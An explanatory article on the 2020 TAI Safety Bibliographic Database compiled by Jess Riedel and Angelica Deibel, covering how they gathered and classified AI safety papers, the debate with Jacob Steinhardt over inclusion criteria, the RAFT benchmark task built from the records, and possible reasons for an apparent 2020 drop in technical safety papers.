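# The TAI Safety Bibliographic Database (2020): how Riedel and Deibel catalogued and counted AI safety research

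## What the database contains and how it was assembled

The TAI Safety Bibliographic Database is a catalogue of research on the safety of transformative artificial intelligence (TAI), meaning AI powerful enough to change society as much as the industrial revolution did. Jess Riedel and Angelica Deibel released its first public version on December 22, 2020, along with an analysis of who had produced the research. They posted it on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, and on LessWrong, a forum that carries much of the informal writing on AI safety.

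Riedel is a physicist at NTT Research, a corporate laboratory for basic research, where he studies how large objects lose their quantum behavior. In the discussion under the post, he called the database "a personal side project, not my day job" and said that neither he nor Deibel had technical expertise in the field. This explains much of their method, since they usually tried to avoid having to judge how important a paper was.

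Riedel and Deibel built the database for two purposes, which they set out in *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* (2020). The first was to help donors assess organizations working on TAI safety, by collecting and analyzing what those organizations had written. The second was to provide a bibliography for later projects such as a living review, a survey article that its authors keep revising as new work appears. The second purpose matches an older interest of Riedel's. In *Jess Riedel on Decoherence, Research and Academia*, an interview with his employer, NTT Research, he said he cared about how science stores, synthesizes and teaches its knowledge, and called the current methods "truly terrible".

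### The donor's problem

In 2020, donors to AI safety could choose among more than a dozen organizations but had little basis for comparing them. A writer who posts as Larks had published a long review every year since 2016 to help them choose. Larks read, summarized and assessed each organization's papers from that year, then compared them with its budget. For the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence in Berkeley, for example, Larks compared the 2020 papers with spending of $1.65 million and reserves of about $3.9 million, enough for roughly 1.8 years at the budget planned for 2021.

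The amount of reading required limited Larks's review. Larks acknowledged that it understated the Berkeley center's output, because it covered only a sample of a large academic group's work but all the work of an organization with a single report. Larks also complained that many organizations never put their finished research on their own websites. A reasonably complete list of who published what directly addresses both problems, and Larks used it that way. In the first comment under the EA Forum post, Larks thanked Riedel and Deibel for lists of papers "that I would have likely missed otherwise". Larks's 2020 review went up a day before the database, so the pair must have shared the lists before either was published.

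Larks in turn gave feedback on the database, and Riedel and Deibel list Larks's annual reviews among the places where they found papers. Neither project is therefore a good check on the other's completeness, since both may well have missed the same papers.

Larks compared output with budgets, but the database records only output, so donors can't work out papers per dollar from it alone. It also contains no ratings of quality. Inclusion means only that a paper is on the right subject and meets a very low standard of seriousness. Citation counts are the closest thing to a measure of merit, but Riedel and Deibel warn that they mostly reflect how much people discuss a paper. Larks's series later ended. A subsequent survey of the field, *shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, refers to "the late Larks reviews" and is not mainly a guide for donors.

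### The organizations and the core set

The compilers identified 17 groups that focus explicitly, at least in part, on TAI safety, and called them safety organizations. Six are university centers: the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) and the Global Priorities Institute (GPI) at Oxford, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI) at Cambridge, the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (CHAI) at Berkeley, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown. DeepMind and OpenAI are AI developers with safety teams. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), AI Impacts, Ought, the Median Group, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) are independent. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) and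 AI Safety Camp mainly support other people's research. BERI assists university groups, and AI Safety Camp trains newcomers by having them work on a project together.

A list of papers fits some of these groups badly, and Riedel and Deibel single out four:

- AI Impacts puts much of its work on a blog and a wiki that it keeps revising. The database takes in only its featured articles.
- BERI does not ask researchers to acknowledge its support, so the papers linked to it reflect only part of what it does.
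- MIRI had stopped publishing its research by default. Apart from some blog posts, its only 2020 entries are papers that had been available as preprints for years and came out formally that year.
- AI Safety Camp's total includes papers from a 2019 spin-off program for more experienced researchers.

Four yes-or-no properties divide all the records.

| Property | One side | Other side | Core set |
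|---|---|---|---|
| Format | Traditional: journal articles, conference papers, books, theses, white papers, manuscripts | Web: blog posts, forum posts, wikis | Traditional |
| Origin | At least one safety organization | No safety organization | Safety organization |
| Subject | Technical safety | Meta safety | Both |
| Date | 2016 or later | 2015 or earlier | 2016 or later |

Technical safety is work on the design and understanding of TAI systems. It includes alignment (getting a system to pursue the aims its makers intend), robustness, and the decision theory that an artificial agent might use. Meta safety is work on everything around the systems, such as planning, forecasting, governance, policy and deployment strategy. The compilers use "white paper" for a report that an academic or policy institution endorses without outside peer review, and "manuscript" for a paper meant for academic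 publication that has not yet been peer reviewed.

Each item has four properties with two possible values each, which makes sixteen combinations. The compilers aimed for near-complete coverage of only two: technical work and meta work from safety organizations, in traditional formats, since 2016. These roughly 360 items are the core set, and nearly all of the published analysis uses them.

The database's boundaries reflect what two people could find out, and they are a poor guide to where the important work was. Riedel and Deibel could email a safety organization to ask what it had published. To find work by researchers outside these organizations, they could only search review articles and the open literature, and they thought such a noisy process would bias the counts. They excluded the years before 2016 because organizations often lack full records from that far back.

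Riedel and Deibel left out web content because their coverage of it was haphazard. In a reply to a comment on the LessWrong copy of their post, *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, they said that the database held 358 web items, including 106 from the AI Alignment Forum, 38 from LessWrong and 17 from the EA Forum, and that the procedure for choosing them had been "pretty random".

Outside the core set, the database has about 570 more items on TAI safety, with significant but incomplete coverage. This brings the total to about 930, but the compilers say they classified more than 1,500 papers. Most of the difference is presumably papers they examined and rejected, which they kept in the library under a separate label.

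### Collecting the records

Riedel and Deibel began with existing bibliographies, drawing on review articles such as a 2018 literature review by Everitt, Lea and Hutter and a long 2020 research agenda by Critch and Krueger. They also used guides to the literature that are not formal reviews, which they call maps. These included Larks's reviews, the spreadsheet of paper summaries behind Rohin Shah's Alignment Newsletter, Victoria Krakovna's list of AI safety resources, and an annotated bibliography from CHAI. They added the publication lists on the organizations' own websites, which they found out of date and hard to process automatically.

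Next they wrote to the organizations to ask for missing papers and corrections, and almost all replied. Riedel remarked that small organizations tended to answer more readily than large ones, so any papers still missing from the core set are probably from the large ones.

Both methods find papers late, because a review article can cite only papers that appeared before it and an organization can report only papers its researchers have mentioned to it. The database therefore undercounts papers from the most recent year, and the compilers chose not to correct for this discovery lag.

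They also had to link each paper to an organization. They usually did this when the paper listed the organization as an author's affiliation or explicitly acknowledged its funding. In a few cases they added a link because the organization told them it had very likely supported the author during the work, or removed one because the organization said its support had been very minor. Many papers are linked to several organizations, so when the analysis needed a count, the compilers split each paper and its citations equally among its organizations.

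In a comment on the post, the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt suggested finding more papers by following citations from relevant papers and checking their authors' web pages. Riedel replied that he and Deibel had tried both methods but gave up because they found too few new papers per hour of work. Choosing which citations to follow also takes expertise that they lacked. Tracing every author at every organization would mean confirming each affiliation, because researchers change employers, and most of that work would lose its value a year later, once the authors had reported their papers anyway.

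Skipping citation trails and personal pages was a sensible way to save effort on a side project, but the people those searches would have found are largely outside the 17 organizations. Riedel conceded that the database had no easy way to track them and that this was "not fair".

Riedel and Deibel kept the records in Zotero, a free reference manager. Given a publication's DOI (the permanent identifier that publishers assign) or its preprint number, Zotero fills in the complete record with one click, and from a title alone it takes two or three. They wrote that the laborious part was dealing with each author and classifying each paper. Their post asks organizations to release machine-readable bibliographies, but by this account that formatting would save them little work. A complete and current list in any format would have provided most of the benefit, and they told organizations wishing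 to join that a list of identifiers was enough.

Each record then received tags. "TechSafety" and "MetaSafety" mark papers that met the criteria, which essentially require that concern about TAI motivated the work. "NotSafety" marks papers that did not meet them, and "AmbiguousSafety" marks papers that looked borderline on a first pass, for later review. Another tag names each safety organization behind the paper, or reads "Other-org" if there was none. Additional tags mark blog posts unlikely to meet the criteria, papers from the 2019 spin-off of AI Safety Camp, and AI Impacts pages that were not featured articles. Anyone who disagrees with how these groups were treated can filter them and recount.

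The compilers added citation counts last. A Zotero plugin by Anton Beloglazov and Max Kuehn looked up each item on Google Scholar and wrote the number into a spare field of the record. When the plugin found nothing, the compilers looked up the number themselves and marked it as a hand count. In a couple of cases they noticed that the plugin had confused one paper with another, and they entered the right figure under a separate code. They do not describe a systematic check for such mix-ups, so others may remain. Google Scholar temporarily blocks users who send too many queries, and the compilers asked for help changing the plugin to avoid this. Nearly every item that can have a citation count has one. Each count is a running total with no dates attached, so the database cannot show when a paper was cited.

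### What the compilers released

The main product is the Zotero library, which anyone can browse online. Visitors can't export a copy from the web interface, so Riedel and Deibel also posted snapshots from the day of release as a Google Sheet, a CSV file, which any spreadsheet program can open, and an RDF file, which Zotero can import. They included a compact version of the spreadsheet for people who only want to read it. Anyone who wanted a later version of the library had to write to them.

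The original post set no terms for reuse. On May 29, 2021, the compilers added a Creative Commons Attribution-ShareAlike 4.0 license, which lets others use, change and republish the database for any purpose as long as they cite it and release any derived work under the same license.

Within a year, *RAFT* (Alex, Lifland and colleagues, 2021), which Riedel coauthored, reused records from the making of the database to test language models. *RAFT* tested whether the models could take over sorting jobs normally given to research assistants. One of its eleven tasks was to decide whether each record was TAI safety research, so it depended on the rejected papers as much as on the accepted ones. The task used 50 records as labeled examples and 1,639 as test items. *RAFT* scored the answers by F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalizes both false alarms and misses.

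Crowdsourced workers with detailed instructions scored 0.609 on this task. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, scored 0.656, and giving every paper the more common label scored 0.344. The workers averaged 0.735 across all eleven tasks, so they found this one harder than most. The scores measure agreement with tags assigned by the database's two compilers, who came from outside the field. A low score could mean that the workers lacked the background to apply the rule, or that the rule left much to individual judgment.

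## Deciding which papers count as safety research

Those workers tried to follow a rule that Riedel and Deibel wrote for their own use and printed in an appendix to their post. It sets four conditions but does not require peer review, so white papers, preprints and book chapters can qualify.

### The inclusion criteria

The condition on motivation caused nearly all the later argument. A paper must be directly motivated by the challenge of getting good outcomes from TAI, and it must add something substantive on that challenge. It doesn't have to mention TAI, because some researchers avoid the subject for the sake of appearances and the compilers did not want to penalize them. Relevance to safety isn't enough, because far too many papers are relevant. The compilers give the example of work on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model err. They think researchers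 usually do this work to improve performance and make near-term systems safer.

Riedel and Deibel separated motivation from relevance by excluding papers that their authors would probably have written even if nobody worried about TAI. They called this judgment "inherently subjective" but accepted it because they wanted to support researchers who care about TAI safety and help them find each other's work.

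A paper must also have substantive content about safety, not only about capabilities (what AI systems can do). The compilers generally exclude papers on the safety of self-driving cars but include papers on the foundations of decision theory for artificial general intelligence (AGI). In a public sample of 50 labeled records, on the data page *tai safety research*, they rejected a 2020 DeepMind blog post about a language model with a longer memory. They accepted another DeepMind post from that year about specification gaming, in which a system satisfies the letter of its objective without doing what its designers wanted.

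To qualify, a work must be written for researchers. This excludes popular books and articles, such as a 2017 *New York Times* piece about teaching AI systems to behave, and papers that only try to recruit researchers. The compilers included Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which reached a wide public, because it has substantial research content.

Finally, a paper must be serious enough, but the standard is very low, and anything a preprint server would host meets it. Blog posts face a higher standard and are included only if they have become notable in the community, which the compilers again called subjective. The compilers could not document every post about TAI safety, but they wanted to include influential ones that were never formally published.

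### Technical or meta

Riedel and Deibel then classify each accepted paper as technical safety or meta safety. Technical safety covers alignment, robustness, verification (proving that a system behaves as specified), corrigibility (designing a system so that people can correct it) and reasoning under logical uncertainty.

Philosophy is harder to place, so Riedel and Deibel sorted it by what it informs. Work on Newcomb's problem counts as technical because it bears directly on how to design an agent that makes decisions. In that problem, a player faces a predictor that has filled a box with money only if it expected the player to take that box alone. Philosophy about how people ought to deploy TAI counts as meta. Riedel and Deibel excluded philosophy narrowly about the moral worth of animals, even though they grant that an AGI with bad goals regarding animals would be a safety risk.

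An academic review of technical research counts as technical. The compilers found the two classes hard to tell apart in writing near the popular level and in very speculative work. *Superintelligence* fits both classes because it discusses the control of AI systems and strategy for developing them.

### What Riedel required of any rule

In the discussion under the post, Riedel listed four requirements that had led to these criteria:

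- The rule cannot depend on a paper's importance or quality, because he and Deibel found these too hard to assess.
- It must admit papers that are explicitly about TAI safety. Riedel gave no reason, presumably because a catalogue of the field would make little sense without them.
- It cannot admit every paper that is merely relevant, because there are "way too many".
- It cannot exclude a paper just for failing to mention TAI safety. He wanted to find and support people at institutions where mentioning it would seem too weird.

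Riedel was willing to give up either the automatic inclusion of explicit papers or the protection for papers that don't mention TAI. He considered the other two requirements crucial because the workload would become unmanageable without them. He had little labor to spare. In the documentation he wrote for Alex and colleagues, he said he volunteered his own time and paid Deibel $20 an hour from personal funds.

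He also explained "motivation" differently from how the appendix does. He meant whatever singles out a topic from all those someone could study, and in particular whether it is unusually likely to lead to TAI safety results. An author's altruism did not matter. He wanted papers that TAI safety researchers would be unusually likely to read and that donors to the field would want to fund.

This test is based on what a piece of work leads to, while the one in the appendix is based on why the work exists. The two tests give different answers for a paper that would have appeared anyway but still helps to make TAI safe. Steinhardt's objection was mostly about such papers.

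### The exchange with Steinhardt

Steinhardt commented on the day of release that the list tilted heavily toward large organizations such as DeepMind and CHAI. The database included AugMix, which presents a method for training image classifiers to cope with altered images, but left out Common Corruptions, which measures how well classifiers cope with such images. Both papers had the same first author, Dan Hendrycks, and the same publication year, but Common Corruptions had four times as many citations. Steinhardt thought the main difference was that AugMix had coauthors at DeepMind.

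Steinhardt found a similar gap in verification research, which means proving that small changes to an input cannot change a network's output. The database included a paper on this by Aditi Raghunathan, Percy Liang and Steinhardt himself, but not work by Eric Wong and Jeremy Cohen from Zico Kolter's group. He thought such omissions hurt junior PhD students most. He acknowledged his own bias but said Hendrycks and Raghunathan would rank at or near the top in most years if the database included all their safety-relevant work.

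Riedel replied that the bias favored safety organizations, not large ones. He called Hendrycks's papers "very borderline" and said he would now leave them out, because he thought they would have been written even if no one were motivated by TAI safety. He added the missing papers by Hendrycks, Wong and Cohen anyway, but guessed that they would be removed in the next year's review for focusing too much on the near term.

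Steinhardt accepted the correction about size but said that DeepMind still benefited, because the database had a fairly comprehensive list of its work on adversarial robustness and left out such work from elsewhere. He argued that if Wong's and Cohen's papers were excluded, about half of DeepMind's should be too, since they were on almost identical topics and in some cases followed up Wong's paper.

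He also criticized the counterfactual test. He agreed that similar papers would probably have come out within three years, but he thought it unreasonable to require papers to be that hard to replace, and he believed that most of the CHAI and DeepMind papers in the database would fail the test too. Judging motivation might also favor organizations, because a compiler who can't see a motive in the paper may infer it from the employer's reputation.

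Riedel said he would drop most of the comparable DeepMind papers too, and he agreed that judging motivation can contribute to organizational bias. He then set out his four requirements and asked Steinhardt to propose a practical alternative.

Steinhardt said he was less worried about younger researchers if the stricter standard also applied to DeepMind and CHAI. But he said the four requirements did not settle the disputed judgment calls, and he could not yet formulate a fifth that would be quick to apply. He instead imagined a small group at MIRI that worked on verification and made little headway in the academic community. He expected that its papers would reliably meet the criteria. Verification had in fact become a busy academic subject, largely because two early papers, by Wong and Kolter and by Raghunathan and colleagues, showed promising ways forward. It seemed perverse to him to favor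 the unsuccessful version of the same research. He proposed including at least the early work that opened a productive line of research relevant to TAI, and for the same reason would have included the first papers on adversarial examples.

Riedel answered that MIRI's hypothetical papers would probably explain their connection to TAI, making the connection easier for him to see. But he said the explanation might also mislead a non-expert like him into overestimating the connection. Faced with inconsistent cases, he would lean heavily toward excluding all of them, including the MIRI papers.

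He liked the idea that a paper's notability could make up for a less direct connection to TAI, and said an ideal database would work this way. But he could not judge notability himself, and even after looking at the abstracts of the two verification papers, he was "unable to tell that they are quite notable". Total citations would not help, because he would need to know how often TAI safety papers cited the work. He needed expert collaborators, or experts willing to judge batches of papers.

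The two men eventually agreed that the same standard should apply wherever a paper's authors work, and that the released database did not fully meet it. DeepMind's total in the original snapshot therefore includes some robustness papers that Riedel himself would have removed. He expected similar inconsistencies for CHAI and OpenAI, which also do much research on near-term safety or on topics unrelated to safety. A stricter rule would therefore probably reduce the totals for these three organizations more than for groups that work on little except TAI.

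They disagreed about which papers build toward TAI safety, and Steinhardt said the disagreement was one of principle. Riedel said he couldn't judge the notability of papers, but his criteria already required that judgment for blog posts.

### Can other people apply the rule?

The RAFT task built from the database's records gives some evidence on whether other people would assign the same labels. Ought got the records from Riedel and Deibel, who had analyzed them with Ought's research tool, Elicit. The task's instructions repeat the inclusion criteria almost word for word, and anything that doesn't meet the criteria gets the label "not TAI safety research".

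Alex and colleagues first gave crowdsourced workers a qualifying round of 20 papers, with 30 labeled ones for reference. Workers who labeled at least ten and reached at least the median accuracy went on to 100 papers drawn at random from the test set. Five workers labeled each paper, and the most common answer became its label. Workers could search the internet and were told to follow the labeled examples if the instructions seemed to conflict with them.

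For each of the two labels, precision P is the share of papers given that label that were labeled correctly, and recall R is the share of papers belonging under that label that the labeler found. The label's F1 score is 2PR/(P + R), and the reported figure is the average of the two F1 scores.

*Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning* (2022) later added a score for T-Few to RAFT's original scores. T-Few adapts an existing language model by training a small number of parameters on the labeled examples. The paper also gives scores for two other training methods, PET and SetFit.

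| Labeler | F1 on the TAI safety task |
|---|---|
| T-Few | 0.736 |
| GPT-3, with labeled examples | 0.656 |
| PET | 0.638 |
| SetFit | 0.628 |
| GPT-2, with labeled examples | 0.612 |
| Crowdsourced workers | 0.609 |
| GPT-Neo, with labeled examples | 0.605 |
| AdaBoost, using counts of words and phrases | 0.556 |
| GPT-3, instructions only | 0.362 |
| Most common label for every paper | 0.344 |

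Comparing the workers with the bottom row overstates how well they did. If a share p of the papers has the more common label, giving that label to every paper scores p/(1 + p), so a score of 0.344 means that about 52% of the test papers had it. With a split this even, tossing a coin for each paper would score about 0.50, only about 0.11 below the workers. Their sample of 100 papers also leaves a margin of error of roughly 0.1 either way, which is too wide to show that GPT-3 did better than them. T-Few's lead over the workers is harder to attribute to chance, and was larger on this task than on any of RAFT's other ten.

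The labeled papers seem to have helped GPT-3 more than the written rule did. In trial runs on the 50 examples, replacing a generic prompt with the real instructions raised its score only from 0.462 to 0.480. Showing it the labeled papers most similar to the one being classified, instead of random ones, raised the score from 0.480 to 0.696. Fifty papers is a small sample, and GPT-3 was poor at following instructions without examples on most of RAFT's tasks. Still, the result is consistent with a rule whose meaning depends largely on how earlier papers were classified.

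Low agreement does not show that the compilers' labels were wrong. Alex and colleagues list this task as one of the four that require subject expertise, and the records omit much of what a labeler needs. Ten of the 50 public examples have no abstract, and even from a full abstract, a labeler can rarely tell whether the researchers would have done the work if they had not been worried about TAI.

High agreement between a model and the compilers would not show that the labels were right. Every public example from the AI Alignment Forum has the safety label, so a model given each post's venue could match the compilers' labels using the venue alone.

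A better test would have several AI safety researchers apply the rule independently, but nobody seems to have run one. Ought's *Dataset Card for RAFT* reports a majority vote of three annotators for the two other datasets Ought introduced, but none for this one. Riedel and Deibel did not publish how often they agreed with each other, and Riedel wrote in RAFT's documentation that "we undoubtedly made mistakes applying this criteria".

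Even experts might not agree closely on which papers count as safety research. Anthropic built a 2026 benchmark from experienced safety researchers' preferences between pairs of research proposals, keeping only the pairs with high agreement. It estimated that other researchers would agree with the labels 77% of the time. Comparing proposals is a different task from classifying papers, but it calls for similar expertise.

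Some labels in the 50 public examples are hard to reconcile with the written criteria. The compilers accepted a 2005 paper by Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom on how often cosmic accidents might destroy a planet, but rejected a 2020 paper on economic growth and existential risk whose abstract mentions AI running amok. They also rejected the Circuits thread, a project to reverse engineer a neural network, but accepted a workshop report on explaining machine learning to regulators and other outsiders.

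The sample gives mixed support to Steinhardt's suspicion about brand names. The compilers left out the Circuits work, although its researchers worked at OpenAI. They also left out a 2020 paper on teaching robots from human corrections that Anca Dragan of CHAI co-wrote, but they accepted a paper by Daniel Brown and colleagues on learning goals from human preferences.

The database also includes Stuart Russell's "Learning agents for uncertain environments". It was published in 1998, when very few machine learning researchers worked on TAI safety, and proposed inferring an agent's goals from its behavior, an idea safety researchers later took up. Including the paper is easier to justify under Steinhardt's proposal to include early work that opened a productive line of research than under the test of whether its author would have written it anyway.

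## Counting papers and citations by year and organization

After classifying the papers, Riedel and Deibel listed the most cited ones, charted output per year, measured how often organizations worked together, and totaled each organization's papers and citations. They warned that measuring research this way has "massive" drawbacks, and compared citations to Twitter, where the most discussed topics are not the most important ones.

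### The most cited papers

Riedel and Deibel ranked the most cited papers for each year from 2016 to 2020, with separate lists for technical safety and meta safety. Unlike the charts of organizations, these lists include work from outside the 17 safety organizations.

The rankings depend heavily on which borderline papers count as TAI safety. Papers closer to near-term subjects, such as self-driving cars or interpretability (working out what happens inside a neural network), have wider audiences and can push other papers down the rankings. The compilers kept them in and advised readers to start at the top and skip any that seemed too far from TAI safety.

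A single decision about whether to include a paper could change which one ranked first. In the comments under Riedel and Deibel's post, Steinhardt pointed out that Common Corruptions, the Hendrycks paper they had left out, would have topped the 2019 list "by a wide margin".

The lists rank papers only against others from the same year. This is fairer than comparing across years because older papers have had longer to collect citations. Riedel and Deibel did not chart citations by year for the same reason.

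### Fractional credit

To compare organizations, Riedel and Deibel split the credit for joint papers equally. If n safety organizations are linked to a paper with c citations, each receives 1/n of a paper and c/n citations.

Suppose three safety organizations share a paper with 90 citations. Each gets credit for a third of a paper and 30 citations, so the organizations' totals add up to the real number of papers and citations. If each got full credit instead, this one paper would add three papers and 270 citations to the totals.

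The equal split does not reflect how much each organization contributed. If one of the three organizations supplied all the authors and another gave only a small grant, both would still get 30 citations. The compilers acknowledged that support is rarely equal but had no practical way to measure it.

The split also leaves out authors outside the 17 organizations, so a paper with one author at DeepMind and nine at unlisted universities counts as a whole paper for DeepMind. This favors organizations whose staff often join projects led elsewhere.

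Riedel and Deibel name CHAI, FHI, DeepMind and OpenAI as the largest contributors to technical safety. Citation totals were so unequal that they had to add a second, enlarged set of plots to make the smaller totals legible. Part of the gap may come from borderline papers by CHAI, DeepMind and OpenAI, since such papers reach wider audiences and so are cited more. A stricter inclusion rule might reduce these organizations' citation counts more than their paper counts.

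### Collaboration and formats

The collaboration table has a row and a column for each safety organization. Each cell gives the share of the row organization's papers that also involved the column organization, with technical and meta safety shown separately. The shading combines the two.

These shares depend on how many papers an organization has published, so a high number may only mean that the organization in that row has published little. For example, if a small organization has 10 technical papers, a large one has 50, and they wrote 5 of them together, the small organization's row shows 0.5 and the large one's shows 0.1.

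The cells on the diagonal give the share of an organization's papers that involved no other safety organization. Many of these papers may still be collaborations, since coauthors outside the 17 organizations don't count.

Another chart divides each organization's output by format, such as conference papers, journal articles and white papers. The compilers note that manuscripts are the only type that has not yet had peer or editorial review. But by their own definition, white papers have had no outside peer review, so a count of the work that outsiders have checked would need to exclude both types.

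### Organizations that the counts describe badly

The totals understate the work of AI Impacts, because it also publishes on a blog and wiki, and of BERI, because researchers don't have to acknowledge its help. They may overstate how much AI Safety Camp produces as a program for newcomers, because its total includes work by the more experienced researchers in the 2019 spin-off.

MIRI is the hardest organization for a donor to assess, because it had decided to keep most of its results private. Its executive director, Nate Soares, announced the policy in November 2018 in *2018 update our new research directions* (2018). Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) called it the most extreme reaction yet to worries about the misuse of AI research, in a field where researchers routinely post papers publicly before peer review.

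Soares gave two main reasons. First, MIRI was looking for basic concepts that would let people think clearly about alignment, and he thought the same concepts might help others build more capable AI. It was very hard to tell in advance which ideas would. Second, he said this worry made researchers, himself included, shy away from new ideas, and that they thought more freely at retreats where everyone had agreed to keep the discussion private.

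One drawback he listed was that donors would find it harder to know whether the work was worth supporting, and he expected MIRI to feel its full effect. The policy should produce a low paper count for MIRI after 2018 whether the research was going well or badly, so donors can't use the count to judge how it was going.

### The fall in 2020

Riedel and Deibel's main finding, which surprised them, was that the number of technical safety papers from safety organizations fell by almost a third between 2019 and 2020. The number of meta safety papers did not fall.

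| Technical papers in traditional formats | 2019 | 2020 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| From safety organizations | 73 | 50 | −23 |
| From all organizations | 92 | 82 | −10 |
| From elsewhere (the difference) | 19 | 32 | +13 |

The last row follows by subtraction. Papers from outside the safety organizations rose by about two thirds, which offset more than half of the fall. But Riedel and Deibel did not aim for complete coverage of outside work, so part of that rise may reflect which papers they happened to find.

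Chance could also explain some of the fall. If papers appeared independently and at the same underlying rate in both years, two counts that add up to 123 would differ by at least this much about one time in twenty. For the 92 and 82 papers from all organizations, a gap of at least 10 would appear about half the time. Real counts vary more than this because one project often produces several papers. Still, the fall occurred at many organizations, including the four largest contributors, and the compilers, who had expected growth, thought it looked systemic.

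Riedel and Deibel listed several possible causes but found none convincing. The fall made them doubt the data enough that they decided not to examine how each organization's output had changed over time. Donors therefore can't use their analysis to learn whether a group is producing more or less research over time.

#### The pandemic

Most of the fall in technical papers was in conference papers, which COVID-19 might explain, though there are reasons to doubt it. The number of meta safety conference papers rose in the same year. Technical and meta papers often go to different conferences, so the pandemic could have reduced only the technical ones. However, a 2026 count at three major machine learning conferences, using a different definition of safety, found 9 safety papers in 2019 and 26 in 2020. Authors also submit conference papers months ahead, so much of the work presented in 2020 was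 finished before the first lockdowns.

Conferences held in December may explain part of the fall in conference papers. The compilers released the database on December 22, and it may still have listed some papers from those conferences as preprints. This would not explain the fall in the total, which includes preprints.

#### A move to blog posts or other organizations

Researchers may have started publishing more of their work on blogs and forums. Including web content, Riedel and Deibel reported 125 "such papers" in 2019 and 161 in 2020, an increase of 29%.

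Riedel and Deibel do not make clear whether these numbers are totals or count only web items. If they are totals for technical work from all organizations, the database held 33 technical web items from 2019 and 79 from 2020. If they count only web items, they account for 286 of the database's 358, leaving only 72 for all other years. The first reading seems more likely.

This is weak evidence on either reading. A blog post is usually a smaller piece of research than a paper, and the compilers chose web items haphazardly. The database may include more posts from 2020 only because the compilers happened to come across more of them.

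The rise from 19 to 32 papers outside safety organizations fits somewhat better with researchers moving to other organizations. But such moves would explain at most 13 of the 23 missing papers, and only if those 13 would otherwise have come from safety organizations. The data don't show whether the additional papers came from researchers who moved or from new researchers who joined the field elsewhere.

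MIRI's policy must have kept it from publishing some papers. But output fell at all four of the largest contributors, and MIRI was not one of them.

#### The dating rule

Riedel and Deibel dated a preprint by its first appearance and a published article by its publication date, so an old preprint moves to a later year when a journal publishes it.

For example, in March 2017 MIRI announced the preprint of *Cheating Death in Damascus*, a paper on a decision theory that Soares helped to develop (*New paper*, 2017). MIRI later updated the page to note that *The Journal of Philosophy* had accepted a revised version in November 2019. The published version came out in May 2020 (Levinstein and Soares, 2020). A bibliography compiled at the end of 2019 would list the paper under 2017, but one compiled a year later would list it under 2020.

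This should make the latest year look busier than it was. Suppose researchers release 60 preprints every year, and journals publish 20 of them the year after. The latest year's count includes its own 60 preprints, none of which journals have published yet, plus 20 from the year before, making 80. The year before gains 20 older papers but loses 20 of its own, so its count stays at 60. The latest year therefore appears a third higher even though output hasn't changed.

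The rule therefore raises the 2020 count, so it cannot be why the count fell. If the compilers had dated every paper by its first appearance, the fall would probably have been larger.

The rule also distorts citation counts. *Cheating Death in Damascus* had three years to collect citations before it officially became a 2020 paper, which gave it an advantage over papers that first appeared that year. The compilers could instead have looked up by hand when each published article first appeared as a preprint, but they thought this would take too much work and produce dates that didn't follow the usual convention.

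#### Discovery lag

Because of the discovery lag, the compilers may not have found many 2020 papers yet. They thought the effect might be large, told readers to trust the 2020 numbers even less than those for earlier years, and expected their coverage of 2020 to improve.

They objected that a lag should have reduced meta safety papers too. If the literature had lagged badly, outside papers should have fallen the most, because the compilers could find them only through the literature, but they rose. Several of the guides the compilers used, including Larks's latest review, also dated from 2020 and covered recent work.

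Slow reporting by the organizations remains a possible cause, and it might have affected technical papers more. An institution knows immediately about a policy report it publishes itself, but may not hear about a researcher's preprint for months. Riedel also suggested that large organizations were less likely than small ones to answer his emails, and DeepMind and OpenAI produced much of the technical work. This explanation is a guess, and it does not account for the rise in meta safety conference papers, which institutions would presumably learn about just as slowly.

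### A second fall in a later dataset

The best evidence that papers were missing came eighteen months later, from a team at the sixth AI Safety Camp. For *Understanding AI alignment research*, Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) started with the papers in Riedel and Deibel's database that were on the preprint server arXiv. They added papers from two other bibliographies, from the Alignment Newsletter and from their own reading, for a total of 707 arXiv papers. The number of papers in their collection dropped steeply after 2019, even though posts on the AI Alignment Forum kept increasing.

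They suspected they had missed recent papers. In their forum summary, *A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview of current AI Alignment Research* (2022), they call the drop "spurious". When a reader asked how they knew, one of the team replied that many of their source lists dated from 2020 or earlier and nobody had updated them since. The team had also been cautious about adding papers by hand, to keep out irrelevant ones.

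To find the missing papers, Kirchner and colleagues trained a classifier:

1. They used an existing language model, SPECTER, to turn each paper's title and abstract into a list of 768 numbers that represents its content.
2. They gathered 1,679 papers that the 707 alignment papers cited but that were not themselves in the collection.
3. They trained a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, on 80% of both groups to tell them apart, and tested it on the other 20%.
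4. They ran it on every paper in arXiv's artificial intelligence section and kept those that scored above 75%.

On the test papers, the classifier reached an AUC of 0.75, which means it scores a randomly chosen alignment paper above a randomly chosen cited paper 75% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. The test was fairly hard because papers that alignment researchers cite often resemble their own. The classifier easily rejected 1,000 papers on quantum physics.

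It added 4,621 papers, more than six times the original number. With these included, the drop disappeared, and arXiv papers increased about as fast as Alignment Forum posts.

The new growth is less certain than the gap in the old lists. The team chose the cutoff by looking at how Forum posts scored and skimming the papers, and it gives no error rate for the papers above the cutoff. Most AI papers are not about alignment, so even a low false positive rate could add many irrelevant papers. For instance, if the classifier wrongly accepted 2% of 100,000 papers, it would add 2,000. AI research as a whole was growing quickly, so the number of errors would grow too and could look like growth in alignment research.

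The training data may have made this worse. A cited paper is normally older than the paper that cites it, so the classifier learned to distinguish alignment papers from papers that were older on average. Kirchner and colleagues noticed that SPECTER's numbers partly reflect when a paper was written, so the classifier may have scored recent papers higher partly because they were recent.

Their drop is also not a fully independent confirmation of the one in 2020. Their data for that year began with Riedel and Deibel's records, so they inherited whatever those records lacked. They were also counting in 2022 with older lists, some of them at least two years old, while Riedel and Deibel had several lists from the year they were counting, so outdated lists should have affected the original analysis less.

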